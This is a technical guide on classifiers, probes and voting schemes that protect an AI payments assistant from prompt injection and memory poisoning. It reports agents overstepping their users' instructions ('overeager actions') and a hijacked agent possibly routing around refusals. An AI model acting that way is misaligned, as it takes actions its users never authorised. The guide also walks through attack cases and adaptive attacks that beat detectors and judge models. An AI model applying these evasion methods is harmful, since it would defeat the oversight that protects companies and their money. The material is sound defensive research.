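The classifier needs an accurate record of the employee's request to check actions against it. The software should save the employee's exact words before the agent opens any outside content, and keep them where the agent can't change them.

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025), which describes Meta's open-source security tools for agents, gives an example of goal hijacking. A user had asked a shopping agent to fill a cart and check out. A product search then returned text claiming that the user wanted to start over and see some saved apartments. The agent concluded that the user had changed the request and opened the property app. Real messages from the user also reached this agent as tool results, which made the false one easier to mistake for a real one. A second model compared the agent's action with the original request and flagged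 the action.

Employees change their minds, so the record must accept updates, but only from the channel where they type. Text that arrived through a link or a paste needs a separate mark.

Some requests are too broad to check actions against. Google Cloud gives the example of a user who tells an agent to read new mail each morning and process what it can, which could cover almost any action. For a standing task, the company deploying the agent could write a narrower instruction, such as preparing payments for invoices that match a purchase order.

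The user's original request can also get lost when a main agent delegates work to a subagent, because the subagent receives the main agent's instruction where a user's request would normally be. A hijacked instruction then looks fully authorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one check when the main agent delegates, while the software can still compare the instruction with the user's words, and another on the subagent's actions before its results go back to the main agent.

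### Choosing the checkpoint

The classifier can check incoming text, tool output, a proposed tool call, or a write to memory. The payments assistant receives mail as tool output, so a scanner that checks only what the employee types would miss it. Awesome Copilot's *Agent Safety*, guidance from a GitHub collection for users of its programming assistant, recommends scanning users' inputs and the arguments of tool calls but doesn't recommend scanning tool results, so a developer who did only what it recommends would leave the assistant open to attacks by mail.

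An injection check naturally belongs on tool output, because the software can still remove the text or attach a warning before the agent reads it. Checks for whether an action is dangerous and whether it matches the user's request belong at the proposed call, the last point before the action takes effect. Claude Code's auto mode, which lets it work without asking permission at each step, checks at both points. One classifier scans tool results and adds a warning to suspicious ones, and another judges proposed actions.

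Memory writes are harder to cover. If the agent saves a record by calling a tool, the company can check that call like any other. But nobody asks for each supplier record individually, so a request check needs the operator's standing rules as well as the employee's words. The false Halden number would then pass, because one of those rules is to keep suppliers' details current. If a separate memory manager saves the records, they bypass this check, so the company needs one inside the manager or at retrieval.

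### Pattern rules and small trained classifiers

The simplest classifier searches for fixed wording. The awesome-copilot collection includes one in a skill called agent-governance. A skill is a file of instructions and sample code that a programming assistant can load for related tasks. The directory entry skills.sh's *agent-governance* counts about 9,700 installations. Its summary lists "semantic intent classification", but the sample code in Playbooks' *agent-governance skill* contains nine text patterns that cover data theft, gaining extra privileges, destroying systems and prompt injection.

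Each pattern has a weight from 0.7 to 0.95. By default, the code rejects any text that matches a pattern weighing at least 0.7, so the weights make no difference. One pattern matches "send all" followed by one word and then "to". It would reject an employee's request to "send all invoices to our auditor" but accept "send all the invoices to our auditor".

This code doesn't take the user's task as input, so it can't perform a request check. The skill also has a danger check, which compares tool names with lists of permitted tools, forbidden tools and tools that need approval. That part is more dependable because tool names don't vary the way sentences do. Both parts take little compute, and an auditor can read every rule. The skill doesn't include measured detection or false positive rates.

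A classifier can instead learn from examples. Meta trained PromptGuard 2, a small language model in LlamaFirewall, on harmless and hostile text to produce a score, and the operator chooses the score at which the software rejects a text. Chennabasappa and colleagues tested it on a private set of English prompts from sources not used in training. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the version with 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) detected 97.5% of hostile prompts and took 92 milliseconds to process 512 tokens. A version with 22 million parameters detected 88.7% and took 19 milliseconds.

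The first PromptGuard detected 21.2% of attacks at the same false positive rate. Yet the two generations had almost the same AUC, which combines performance across all thresholds, with 0.987 for the old model and 0.98 for the larger new one. A buyer should therefore ask for the detection rate at a stated false positive rate, since a classifier with a high AUC can still miss most attacks at a false positive rate a business could tolerate.

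The first PromptGuard tried to detect goal hijacking in general. Meta's researchers abandoned this because the classifier flagged too much harmless text when it didn't know the user's intent or the application's purpose. PromptGuard 2 looks only for explicit techniques, such as telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions, and the researchers recommend a language model for subtler cases.

### A language model as judge

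AlignmentCheck, which Meta labels experimental, uses a separate LLM to check the agent's actions after each step. The LLM needs no special training, and its instructions include a few worked examples. It receives the user's request, the earlier steps and the latest action, then writes an observation, its reasoning and a verdict on whether the action pursues an unintended goal.

Chennabasappa and colleagues built a test of 600 scenarios, half of them hostile, on a simulated smartphone. With Llama 4 Maverick as judge, AlignmentCheck detected over 83% of hijacks and wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless cases. Smaller judges raised many more false alarms. In the shopping example, the smallest one, Llama 3.2 1B, reached the correct verdict only by wrongly flagging the agent's legitimate product search.

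The researchers also tested their tools on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of 97 tasks in which hostile instructions arrive in tool results. They replayed stored runs from ten models and counted an attack as stopped if a scanner flagged the run at any step:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 (86 million parameters) | 7.5% | 47.0% |
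| AlignmentCheck with Llama 4 Maverick | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.8% | 42.7% |

AlignmentCheck stopped more attacks, but it also blocked about a tenth of the harmless tasks the agents would otherwise have completed. The 2.5% figure from Meta's own test might lead a buyer to expect a much smaller loss. A live agent might respond to a refusal by finding another way to do the task or carry out the attack, which a replay can't show. All the attacks were of one type, and none was adaptive.

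AlignmentCheck is also slower. Two checks in a sample log took 0.86 and 1.49 seconds, so a ten-step task could take 9 to 15 seconds longer. Chennabasappa and colleagues recommend full checks for agents that handle sensitive data or critical actions, and are exploring a version that runs only when the stakes are high. The payments assistant could run the check before sending payments or mail and skip it when searching the inbox.

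An attacker can aim hostile text at the judge as well as the agent. AlignmentCheck reduces this risk by withholding tool results from the judge. Auto mode does the same, and Anthropic argues that its classifier rarely needs them. If a file tells the agent to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier can see, without reading the file, that the user never asked for this. But without tool results, it can't tell whether a value came from a genuine lookup or was made up. In the Halden case, the judge would see an account number but not its source.

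The two designs differ in whether the classifier sees the agent's reasoning. AlignmentCheck includes it because agents often say why they are acting, such as that a website told them to transfer money. Anthropic removes it because an agent can argue for a bad action, such as by claiming that the user had already approved it. When Anthropic's engineers gave the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on a test of overeager actions, where the agent exceeds its instructions without any attacker. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that users had clearly asked for.

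Anthropic's test doesn't show which design works better against hijacking, because it included no hostile text. For payments, leaving out the agent's reasoning seems the safer start. A hijacked agent may repeat the attacker's justification, and a payment form has few fields that need explaining.

Google Cloud sells a managed service called semantic governance that checks whether an agent's tool calls are dangerous and whether they match the user's request. A gateway intercepts the model's response before the agent can carry out the tool call in it. The service gives the proposed call to an LLM along with the user's prompt, the chat history, descriptions of the tools and the company's rules in plain English. If the call doesn't match the user's request or breaks a rule, the gateway replaces it with a refusal and a reason. For example, if a user asks for a calendar summary and the model proposes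 sending an email, the service should refuse the call.

Google Cloud advises administrators to write rules with exact limits and the tool's own terms, because an LLM applies "$50" more reliably than "reasonable". In one of its examples, a rule forbids launching a marketing campaign without a manager's approval, and the service refuses the launch until the user writes that a named manager has approved it. This is a weakness, because the service has only the user's word for the approval. An accounts department should instead look for the approval in its payment system, and it can enforce limits on amounts with ordinary code rather than an LLM.

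Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* explains that administrators can switch off the comparison with the user's request, leaving only the written rules, so a buyer should check this setting. The same guide describes a dry-run mode that logs verdicts but blocks nothing. Google's guidance for administrators doesn't include detection or false positive rates, so a company would need to measure them on its own traffic, which it can do in dry-run mode before turning on enforcement. In a sample log entry for one refund, the check used 1,859 tokens. The service can't check streamed responses, so the agent has to wait for each complete response.

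### A probe on internal states

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces lists of numbers, called hidden states, that represent what it has read so far. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers instead of the model's written answer. In *MIND*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) use a probe to compare each retrieved memory with the user's initial request. They had noticed that an agent's attention to that request declined over a session, and declined faster when the agent retrieved poisoned memories.

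MIND runs the session text, including the retrieved memory, through a copy of Llama-3.1-8B and takes the hidden state at the memory's last token. It joins this to the hidden state for the initial request, which makes a list of 8,192 numbers. A trained encoder compresses the list to 64 numbers, written $z$, to discard repetition and irrelevant detail. During training, the following term teaches the encoder to relate memories to the request:

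$$L_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} d_i + \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} \max(0,\, m_a - d_i)$$

Here $B$ is the set of harmless examples, $A$ the set of poisoned ones, and $d_i$ the distance between example $i$ and the user's request in the compressed space. Training reduces the distance for harmless memories and pushes poisoned ones at least a margin $m_a$ away. MIND then accepts a memory only if $z^\top w_k < t_k$ for every one of several boundaries $k$, where training sets the direction $w_k$ and the limit $t_k$. Several boundaries can enclose a more complicated region than one can, which helps when attacks differ from each other.

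The probe reads the internal states of a small Llama model rather than those of the agent it protects. Liu and colleagues used the same Llama model for all four agents they tested, including two that they could reach only through a provider's interface. The method therefore works with commercial models, but the Llama model may process a memory differently than the agent does.

MIND was trained on AgentPoison attacks and tested on question-answering tasks with triggers it hadn't encountered. On average, poisoned memories appeared in 19.6% of retrievals, compared with 46.7% without a defence. When they did appear, they influenced the agent in 33.9% of cases, compared with 72.8%. In a separate test with MINJA, the attacker stored 4.3% of the records it tried to plant, instead of 49.7%. MIND added negligible delay and was 20.6% faster than a defence that used an LLM to audit each memory.

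MIND reduced the agents' wrong answers only about as much as two other defences did. In Liu and colleagues' AgentPoison test, the share of wrong answers, averaged across the four agents, fell from 55.9% without a defence to 31.3% with MIND, 31.8% with a filter that rejects unusual wording, and 31.6% with a small trained text classifier. In the MINJA test, an LLM judge that read only the users' requests let in about 0.5% of planted records, fewer than MIND did. MIND also needed a threshold of 0.8 for one set of tasks and 0.58 for the other, so a company would have to tune it for its own work.

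MIND could screen supplier records as the payments assistant retrieves them, but it doesn't check payment calls. The planted memories in the AgentPoison test contained instructions to reverse the answer or say the agent didn't know, which conflicts with the request. MIND would probably accept the record with Halden's false account number, because it is the kind of record the agent needs to carry out a request to pay Halden.

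### Defining the labels

Two classifiers can receive the same information and disagree because their instructions define a bad action differently. Under AlignmentCheck's instructions, the judge should accept any action related to the user's objective, even if it isn't directly aligned, and should accept when in doubt. Anthropic's classifier treats everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to pay Halden and the assistant also proposes to update Halden's bank details. AlignmentCheck would probably allow the update because it is related to the payment, while Anthropic's classifier would block it.

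*The Task Shield* (2024) offers a graded alternative, in which a judge compares each tool call with every instruction in the user's task. The judge distinguishes calls that contribute directly, reasonable intermediate steps, and calls that contribute nothing. Intermediate steps receive a score between 0 and 1. Looking up an invoice before paying it would count as an intermediate step. The company can adjust the score threshold, but someone still has to decide how much an update to bank details contributes to a payment.

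A sensible policy would use the lenient definition for actions the company can undo and the strict one for payments, outgoing mail and supplier records. Anthropic similarly lets file searches and edits within the user's project skip the classifier. But a strict definition can flag legitimate actions. One of Anthropic's examples of an action to block is cancelling a job that the agent guessed the user meant, because the user never named it. An employee who asks to pay Halden doesn't name the account number either, so the same logic would flag every normal payment.

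Consent is hard to judge even for a strong model. Anthropic tested its classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour. It blocked 0.4% of the normal calls and missed 17% of the overeager actions, though the second figure is rough because there were so few cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that something the user said had authorised the action. A vague instruction from an employee, such as "sort out Halden", could cause the same mistake.

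Anthropic's classifier reaches those results in two stages. A quick first pass, which gives only a yes or no, blocked 8.5% of normal calls and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones. The classifier then reconsiders anything the first pass flagged, this time reasoning in writing. The second stage removed most of the false alarms but also let through some of the dangerous actions that the first had flagged.

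### Choosing the response

The software has to act on a classifier's verdict by allowing the step, blocking it or asking a person. The agent-governance skill has a label for human review, but its sample code raises an error for a tool that needs review, just as it does for a forbidden one. A developer who copies the code would have to build the approval step separately. Google's service likewise returns only a verdict to allow or deny.

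When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and lets the agent look for a safer way to continue the task. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, it asks the user how to proceed. After a false alarm, the agent therefore only has to retry, and a hijacked agent can't keep trying variations indefinitely. Auto mode also has a category of actions it never approves, such as sending secrets outside the company. For the payments assistant, forwarding invoices to an unknown address belongs in that category.

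The software also needs a rule for when the classifier fails. Awesome Copilot recommends denying the action, and Google's sample configuration does so. This does little harm for payments, since most can wait an hour.

Asking a person to approve an agent's actions works only if the person checks each request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests they receive. Anthropic also hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

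Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and the testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than an employee releasing company money. The decline over a session is still a good reason to ask for approval only for the few actions that matter. For a payment, the approval screen should take the account number directly from the payment form and show it beside the number used for the supplier's last payment. It should leave out the assistant's explanation of why the payment is correct.

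## Setting the classifier's threshold and finding what it misses

A company that wants its staff to check only a few alarms needs a classifier that rarely raises false ones. The share of alarms that are false depends on both how rare attacks are and how good the classifier is.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a large group of companies uses the payments assistant in all its offices. The assistant takes 100,000 actions a day, and 10 of them are hostile. A classifier with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate flags 9 or 10 of the hostile actions and about 1,000 of the harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, it would raise about 10 false alarms a day, and roughly half of all alarms would be real. The review times below assume two minutes per alarm.

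| False positive rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 34 hours |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 100 | 9% | 3.7 hours |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% | 39 minutes |

If $\pi$ is the share of actions that are hostile, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$P(\text{hostile} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

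When attacks are this rare, $f$ matters much more than $d$. Perfect detection would add half a true alarm a day, and there would still be 1,000 false ones.

The blog gu-log (2026) reproduces the error rates of Anthropic's two-stage classifier. At those rates, the first stage alone would raise about 8,500 false alarms a day here, and both stages together about 400. If attacks resembled the overeager actions in Anthropic's test, the second stage would also miss about one more of the ten. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a false positive rate of 5.7% for a full set of defences, mostly because harmless documents contained language that resembled instructions, which is also common in invoices.

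A measured false positive rate of zero can also mislead if the test was small. When a classifier raises no false alarms on $n$ harmless items, its true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), a separate study from the one behind MIND, ran 15 injection detectors on 1,872 harmless tool outputs from two agent benchmarks. The smaller version of PromptGuard 2 flagged none of them, but its true rate could be as high as 0.16%, or 160 false alarms a day for the group. Supporting a claim of 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless items with no false alarms. The group could collect that many in a day with a dry run.

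The test items also have to resemble ordinary work. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector whose first false positive rate came from sessions that contained poisoned memories but leaked no data. The detector raised false alarms in 39.3% of 4,360 ordinary sessions, whose memory held only facts such as meeting times and contact details.

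### Choosing the threshold from the costs

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more attacks and raises more false alarms, so the right setting depends on what each mistake costs.

Let $p$ be the probability that a particular action is hostile, $L$ the loss if a hostile action goes ahead, and $F$ the cost of blocking a harmless one. Allowing the action costs $pL$ on average, and blocking it costs $(1-p)F$. Blocking is cheaper when

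$$p > \frac{F}{F+L}$$

If a fraudulent payment loses €20,000 and blocking a genuine one costs €20 of an employee's time, the software should block any payment with more than about a 0.1% chance of being hostile. An alarm from the classifier in the table's first row has a 0.9% chance of being real, which is enough to justify stopping a payment even though almost every such alarm is false. For an inbox search, where a hostile action might cost €10 and a wrongly blocked one €1, the threshold is about 9%, so the software should ignore the same alarm. A single threshold for all tools will therefore be too strict for some or too loose for others.

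The software can also ask a person. Let $R$ be the cost of a review and $h$ the share of hostile actions that the reviewer stops, and assume the reviewer never rejects a genuine payment. Asking then costs $R + p(1-h)L$. This is cheaper than allowing the action when $p > R/(hL)$, and cheaper than blocking it when

$$p < \frac{F-R}{F+(1-h)L}$$

If a review costs €2 and the reviewer stops 90% of fraudulent payments, asking the reviewer is the best choice when the chance of fraud is between 0.011% and 0.89%. If the reviewer stops only 13.6%, the rate Anthropic's paid testers achieved, that range shrinks to between 0.074% and 0.104%, so with an inattentive reviewer the software should almost always decide by itself.

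These formulas need a probability, and a classifier's score usually isn't one. Suppose developers trained a classifier on equal numbers of hostile and harmless items, and it gives an action a score of 0.9. Even if the score is accurate for the training data, it means a 90% chance that the action is hostile only where half of all actions are hostile. Where one action in 10,000 is hostile, the same evidence gives a probability of about 0.09%. The payment rule above would then call for a score threshold of about 0.91. The 15 detectors that Liu tested have a default threshold of 0.5, which would block payments with a 0.01% chance of being hostile.

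The share of hostile actions also varies between tools, because attackers care more about payments than about inbox searches. A company should estimate this share separately for each tool, and will have to guess at first. Doubling the guess halves the strength of evidence the classifier needs to flag an action, so it helps to check whether the threshold would still be a good choice if the guess were ten times too high or too low.

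### Rewording and unfamiliar formats

Fixed rules miss wording that nobody anticipated, and trained classifiers have a similar weakness. To measure this weakness, Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each benchmark task, first without an attack and then with hostile text planted in the data. The table gives the percentage of planted attacks that each of four detectors caught when its threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless items.

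| Detector | AgentDojo (office and banking tools) | τ-bench (shop records) | BIPIA (emails, tables and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| PromptGuard 2, 86 million parameters | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| Prismor | 72.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 |

PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA examples, which explains its best result. The data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks using those 53 instructions and 55.8% of the rest, so training on the instructions didn't help when the surrounding format was new. Liu's three figures for the larger PromptGuard 2 are all far below the 97.5% that Meta measured on its own prompts.

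False alarms were more consistent, in that a detector that flagged many harmless outputs on one agent benchmark tended to do so on the other. PIGuard gave the highest possible score to a message confirming a password change, and at its default threshold its false alarms would have stopped 59.8% of AgentDojo tasks. A company can therefore learn a lot about a detector's false alarms by running it on its own tool outputs, but it can learn little from a published detection rate about how many attacks the detector would catch in its own mail.

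A reworded attack shows up in the logs as a low-scoring email followed by an action the employee didn't request. If the company also runs a request check, it should look for sessions where the injection check passed every email and the request check then blocked something. A series of similar emails with falling scores suggests that a sender is trying different wordings.

### False facts and wrong targets

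A false fact such as Halden's new account number leaves only "allow" verdicts in the log. An investigator can trace the payment back to the email only if the log records which stored entry supplied each field in the payment form and which email that entry came from. Ordinary code that detects a new account number for an existing supplier provides the useful alarm.

An action can also fit the task but go to the wrong recipient. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send June's statement to the auditor, and text in an earlier email has supplied a false address for the auditor. The assistant uses the right tool to send the right document to the false address. The request named no address, so a check against the request has nothing to compare the false one with. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates attacks to suit each defence, found that attacks succeeded considerably more often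 when the user's request was vague. The log would show one permitted message to an address the company has never used before. Checking recipients against a list of known addresses would catch it. Anthropic has added a similar check to auto mode, which now looks up whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on tasks of this kind, where the user's aim was clear but the intended target was not. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports the results for 253 actions in 128 scenarios. Auto mode failed to stop 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's permission, and it stopped 19.8% of the legitimate ones. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so the miss rate on everyday work should be lower. Many of the misses were file edits, which the classifier doesn't check. Unchecked actions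 leave no verdict in the classifier's log, so a company should compare its list of tools with the tools that appear there.

### Permitted steps and persuaded judges

A series of permitted actions can add up to a harmful one. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) repeat an example from earlier research in which listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine but together amount to a ransomware attack. A hijacked payments assistant might change Halden's contact address one day, ask the new address to confirm the bank details the next, and store the reply on the third. Each action looks like normal upkeep of supplier records. A log organised by session would separate the three entries, so the company should also be able to list all entries for a single supplier.

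A judge model that reads the hostile text can be misled by the same argument that misleads the agent. An email that presents a payment as a necessary step in the employee's task may convince both, particularly if they are versions of the same model. Liu gave two small general-purpose models the user's request and each tool output, and asked whether the output was meant to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. The models caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks on the agent benchmarks, with a 1% false alarm rate. Those attacks targeted the agent, and a judge would probably do worse against text written to persuade it too.

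Withholding tool results from the judge, as AlignmentCheck and auto mode do, removes most of this risk. Hostile text may still reach the judge through the parts of a tool call that the agent fills in, such as a payment's reference line. When a judge has been misled, its written explanation often shows the error, for instance by mentioning an approval that appears in an email but nowhere in what the employee typed. The company can search for such claims if it stores the explanations with the verdicts.

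### A planted policy and a wrong diagnosis

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (May 2026) studied what happens after a company notices that its agents are misbehaving. Three agents prepared reports for executives. One collected data, one analysed it and one wrote the report, and all three searched the same store of 90 genuine policy documents. The attacker could upload one document, which read like a company policy and led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that data protection rules exclude from such reports.

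The researchers wrote or generated 70 of these documents, 50 about finance and 20 about health records. When the agents ran on gpt-oss-20b, a planted document raised the share of their outputs that contained a forbidden identifier by 69 percentage points on average. With four other small models, the increase was 51 to 64 points. In 59 of 65 cases, gpt-oss-20b cited the planted document in its reasoning as the authority for including the identifier. The researchers then tracked the effects of the 14 most effective documents over 20 sessions with four models. By the fifth session, the share of outputs free of forbidden identifiers had fallen to about a fifth of its starting level, and it stayed there.

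Four safety classifiers checked each document when it entered the store and whenever an agent retrieved it, then checked the final report. In the paper's detailed results, only AprielGuard and Granite Guardian returned "safe" at every checkpoint, although the paper's summary claims that all four did. LlamaGuard 3 flagged 20% of the final reports, and WildGuard flagged 30% of the reports and 14% of the documents on entry. Still, 54 of the 70 documents got past all four. AprielGuard's result is more worrying than Granite Guardian's because its developers trained it to detect memory poisoning.

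Ahad and colleagues attribute this to the policy style. To test the idea, they rewrote five of the documents as blunt orders. WildGuard caught four, but AprielGuard and Granite Guardian still caught only one each. Five documents are too few to show whether the style is the cause.

The researchers next applied three published methods for finding the cause of an agent's failure to 64 confirmed failures, all caused by a planted document. One method attributed all 64 to the model, another attributed half to the model and half to the memory, and the third gave no clear result for any. Ahad and colleagues call this the Misattribution Gap. A company that wrongly blames the model will retrain or replace it but leave the document in the memory store, and the failure will return.

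They also offer a proof that no audit of the model alone can distinguish a poisoned memory from a faulty model. The proof assumes that a planted policy looks the same as a harmless one in the log. That holds for an automatic audit that ignores the content of memory, but a person could read the agents' reasoning, see which document they kept citing, and ask who uploaded it. Before retraining anything, the company should rerun the failed task with an empty memory. If the fault disappears, the model is probably sound.

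Ahad and colleagues tested three defences of their own:

- Counterfactual Composition Testing is a more thorough version of that rerun. After a confirmed failure, software removes stored documents one at a time, starting with those that agents retrieve most often, and repeats the task until the failure stops. It found the planted document in 21 of 25 attacks and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios. These figures come from the sixth version of the experiment, which was the first to meet all the researchers' targets.
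- Retrieval Concentration Monitoring flags documents that turn up in response to very different queries. It separated the planted documents perfectly from the harmless ones. Of 25 attempts to rewrite a planted document, none evaded the monitor and kept its effect, but the researchers concede that several narrow documents, each aimed at one agent, might do so.
- Memory-Persistent Information-Flow Control labels uploaded documents as external and keeps the label between sessions. On retrieval, it deletes sentences that tell agents which fields to include. It blocked 107 of 110 attacks. The researchers warn that an attacker could reword those sentences, and that a summary of a labelled document loses the label.

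In the Halden case, only the first of these is likely to help, and only after the payment has gone wrong. Halden's record comes up only when someone asks about Halden, so it would look normal to the monitor. The false account number contains no instruction that could be deleted, although a label that survived for five weeks would give the payment software a reason to distrust the number.

### Attackers who know the defence

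Most of the detection rates above come from attacks that existed before the test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead attacked 12 published defences, giving the attacker knowledge of each defence and a large computing budget. Most of these defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The researchers adapted three kinds of automated search to the defences, in which a program repeatedly proposed new wording, tried it and used the result to improve the next attempt. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

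Ten of the 12 defences were meant to stop prompt injection. The automated attacks produced these results:

| Type of defence | Result of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Marking trusted text, or repeating the user's request in the prompt | Success above 95% for both (as low as 1% with static attacks) |
| Training the model to ignore injected instructions | 96% for MetaSecAlign (2% with static attacks), every case tested for StruQ |
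| Separate detectors | Above 90% for Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, 71% for PIGuard |
| Hidden tests that the attacker shouldn't know about | 95% for MELON, and over 80% accuracy on the attacker's substitute task for Data Sentinel |

The other two defences were meant to stop users from extracting harmful content, and the attacks succeeded against them in 96% to 100% of cases. On a smaller set of scenarios, the human participants together succeeded in every one, while an automated search succeeded in 69%.

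Later tests have confirmed the main result with weaker attackers. *AutoDojo* used a small number of queries and no special training, and still raised the success rate against PIGuard from zero to 28.0% with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks that tried to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that didn't fail was ordinary program code that checked each reply before delivery, which leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such code can only recognise secrets it has been given, but a payments system already stores its suppliers' existing account numbers.

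Defences that check actions rather than text may do better. *AutoDojo* found that some defences built into the surrounding system protected against its attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that injection is a problem of what the agent is authorised to do, but notes that the developers of these defences had mostly tested them against fixed sets of attacks. Some newer work has started to address this. *AttriGuard* (2026), for example, presents a test in which the attacker has a description of the defence and 200 attempts at each case. Buyers should ask vendors for a test of this kind.

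The models themselves have become harder to hijack. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind used up to 16 cooperating agents to search for successful injections in 100 scenarios, with the models' safety classifiers turned off. An attack succeeded if the model made one particular tool call unrelated to the user's task, harmful or not. Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 87 scenarios when the attackers had 150 attempts each, and in 66 when they had 320. Three open-weight models resisted in one scenario each at 320 attempts. When the attackers were weaker Gemini models, Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios at 150 attempts, so a good result today may not last once attackers have better models.

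### What a beatable classifier is worth

Defenders reply that a classifier can be useful even if a determined attacker can beat it. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, because detectors are easy to install and stop some unskilled attacks. Anthropic reports that in tests it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with an automatic reviewer. The researchers had optimised those attacks against another model, so the test measures protection from reused attacks. Attacks on Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time without auto mode and never with it, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks left to stop.

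A classifier that is poor at blocking attacks can still be good at warning of them. Suppose it catches 60% of hostile emails, and an attacker sends five with unrelated wording. The chance that it flags at least one is 99%, because the chance of missing all five is only $0.4^5 \approx 1\%$. The chance that at least one gets through is 92%, because the chance of catching all five is only $0.6^5 \approx 8\%$. Real emails from one attacker would share wording, which makes it more likely that all five get through.

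The warning helps only if it arrives before the damage and someone acts on it. After one flagged email, the software could hold every payment and memory update that depends on the same sender until an employee has reviewed them. The attacker can also avoid triggering any alarm by practising elsewhere, since PIGuard and PromptGuard 2 are free to download and anyone can subscribe to many commercial assistants. The attackers in Nasr and colleagues' detector tests received the detector's score after every attempt, which someone emailing the accounts department normally wouldn't. The company should therefore never send an automatic reply that reveals whether the classifier blocked a message. It should also have someone who knows all of its checks try to beat them before the assistant handles real money.

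## Putting stored memories to a vote

An intent classifier would allow the poisoned Halden payment. A vote lets the software compare the false record with other models' outputs or with the other records in the store.

Researchers and vendors use words like "voting" and "consensus" for three different designs. In a write jury, several models judge a new memory before the software stores it. In a model panel, several models answer the same question from the same retrieved memories, and the software compares their answers. In a split-memory vote, one model answers the question several times and reads a different part of the memory each time.

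Voting on a memory before the agent saves it is easy to confuse with comparing memories after retrieval. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a defence called A-MemGuard as requiring agreement before the agent saves a memory, but A-MemGuard compares memories after retrieval, and it can run on a single model. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor what the voters vote on, when they vote, and what information each voter receives.

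To compare the designs, suppose the payments assistant saves a record each time it learns Halden Paper's account number. Four records come from invoices the company has paid, and they match. The fifth comes from the email in which the attacker claimed that Halden had changed banks. The employee asks the assistant to pay the latest invoice.

### A jury before storage

When the assistant proposes to save a record, the software holds it and sends it to, say, three models from different developers. Each model returns "store" or "reject", so the software can count the votes without interpreting any text, and it follows whichever answer gets at least two votes. A tie is possible only if a model fails to reply or answers "unsure", and the software can treat either as a vote to reject.

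Majority rule isn't always the best choice. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) restates the classic result that a committee's accuracy approaches 100% as it grows, if each member is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. It also reports that using committees made LLM judging more robust to prompt injection. But judges that see each memory in isolation may be wrong more than half the time. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark in which LLM detectors missed 66% of poisoned entries, because most looked harmless on their own.

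A judge that misses 66% detects 34%. If each of three such judges also wrongly rejects 5% of harmless records, and their errors are independent, the results are:

| Rule for rejecting a record | Poisoned records rejected | Harmless records rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 34% | 5% |
| Any of the three objects | 71% | 14% |
| At least two object | 27% | 0.7% |
| All three object | 4% | 0.01% |

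The majority vote rejects fewer poisoned records than a single judge does, and mainly helps by removing false alarms. Supplier bank details rarely change, so a company could reasonably let any one judge block a change to them and accept the extra reviews.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement with two judges in sequence. One model scores the candidate memory on qualities such as potential for harm and conflict with other memories, and ordinary code compares the result with a threshold. A second model then looks for signs that a prompt injection compromised the first. The software drops the memory if either check fails.

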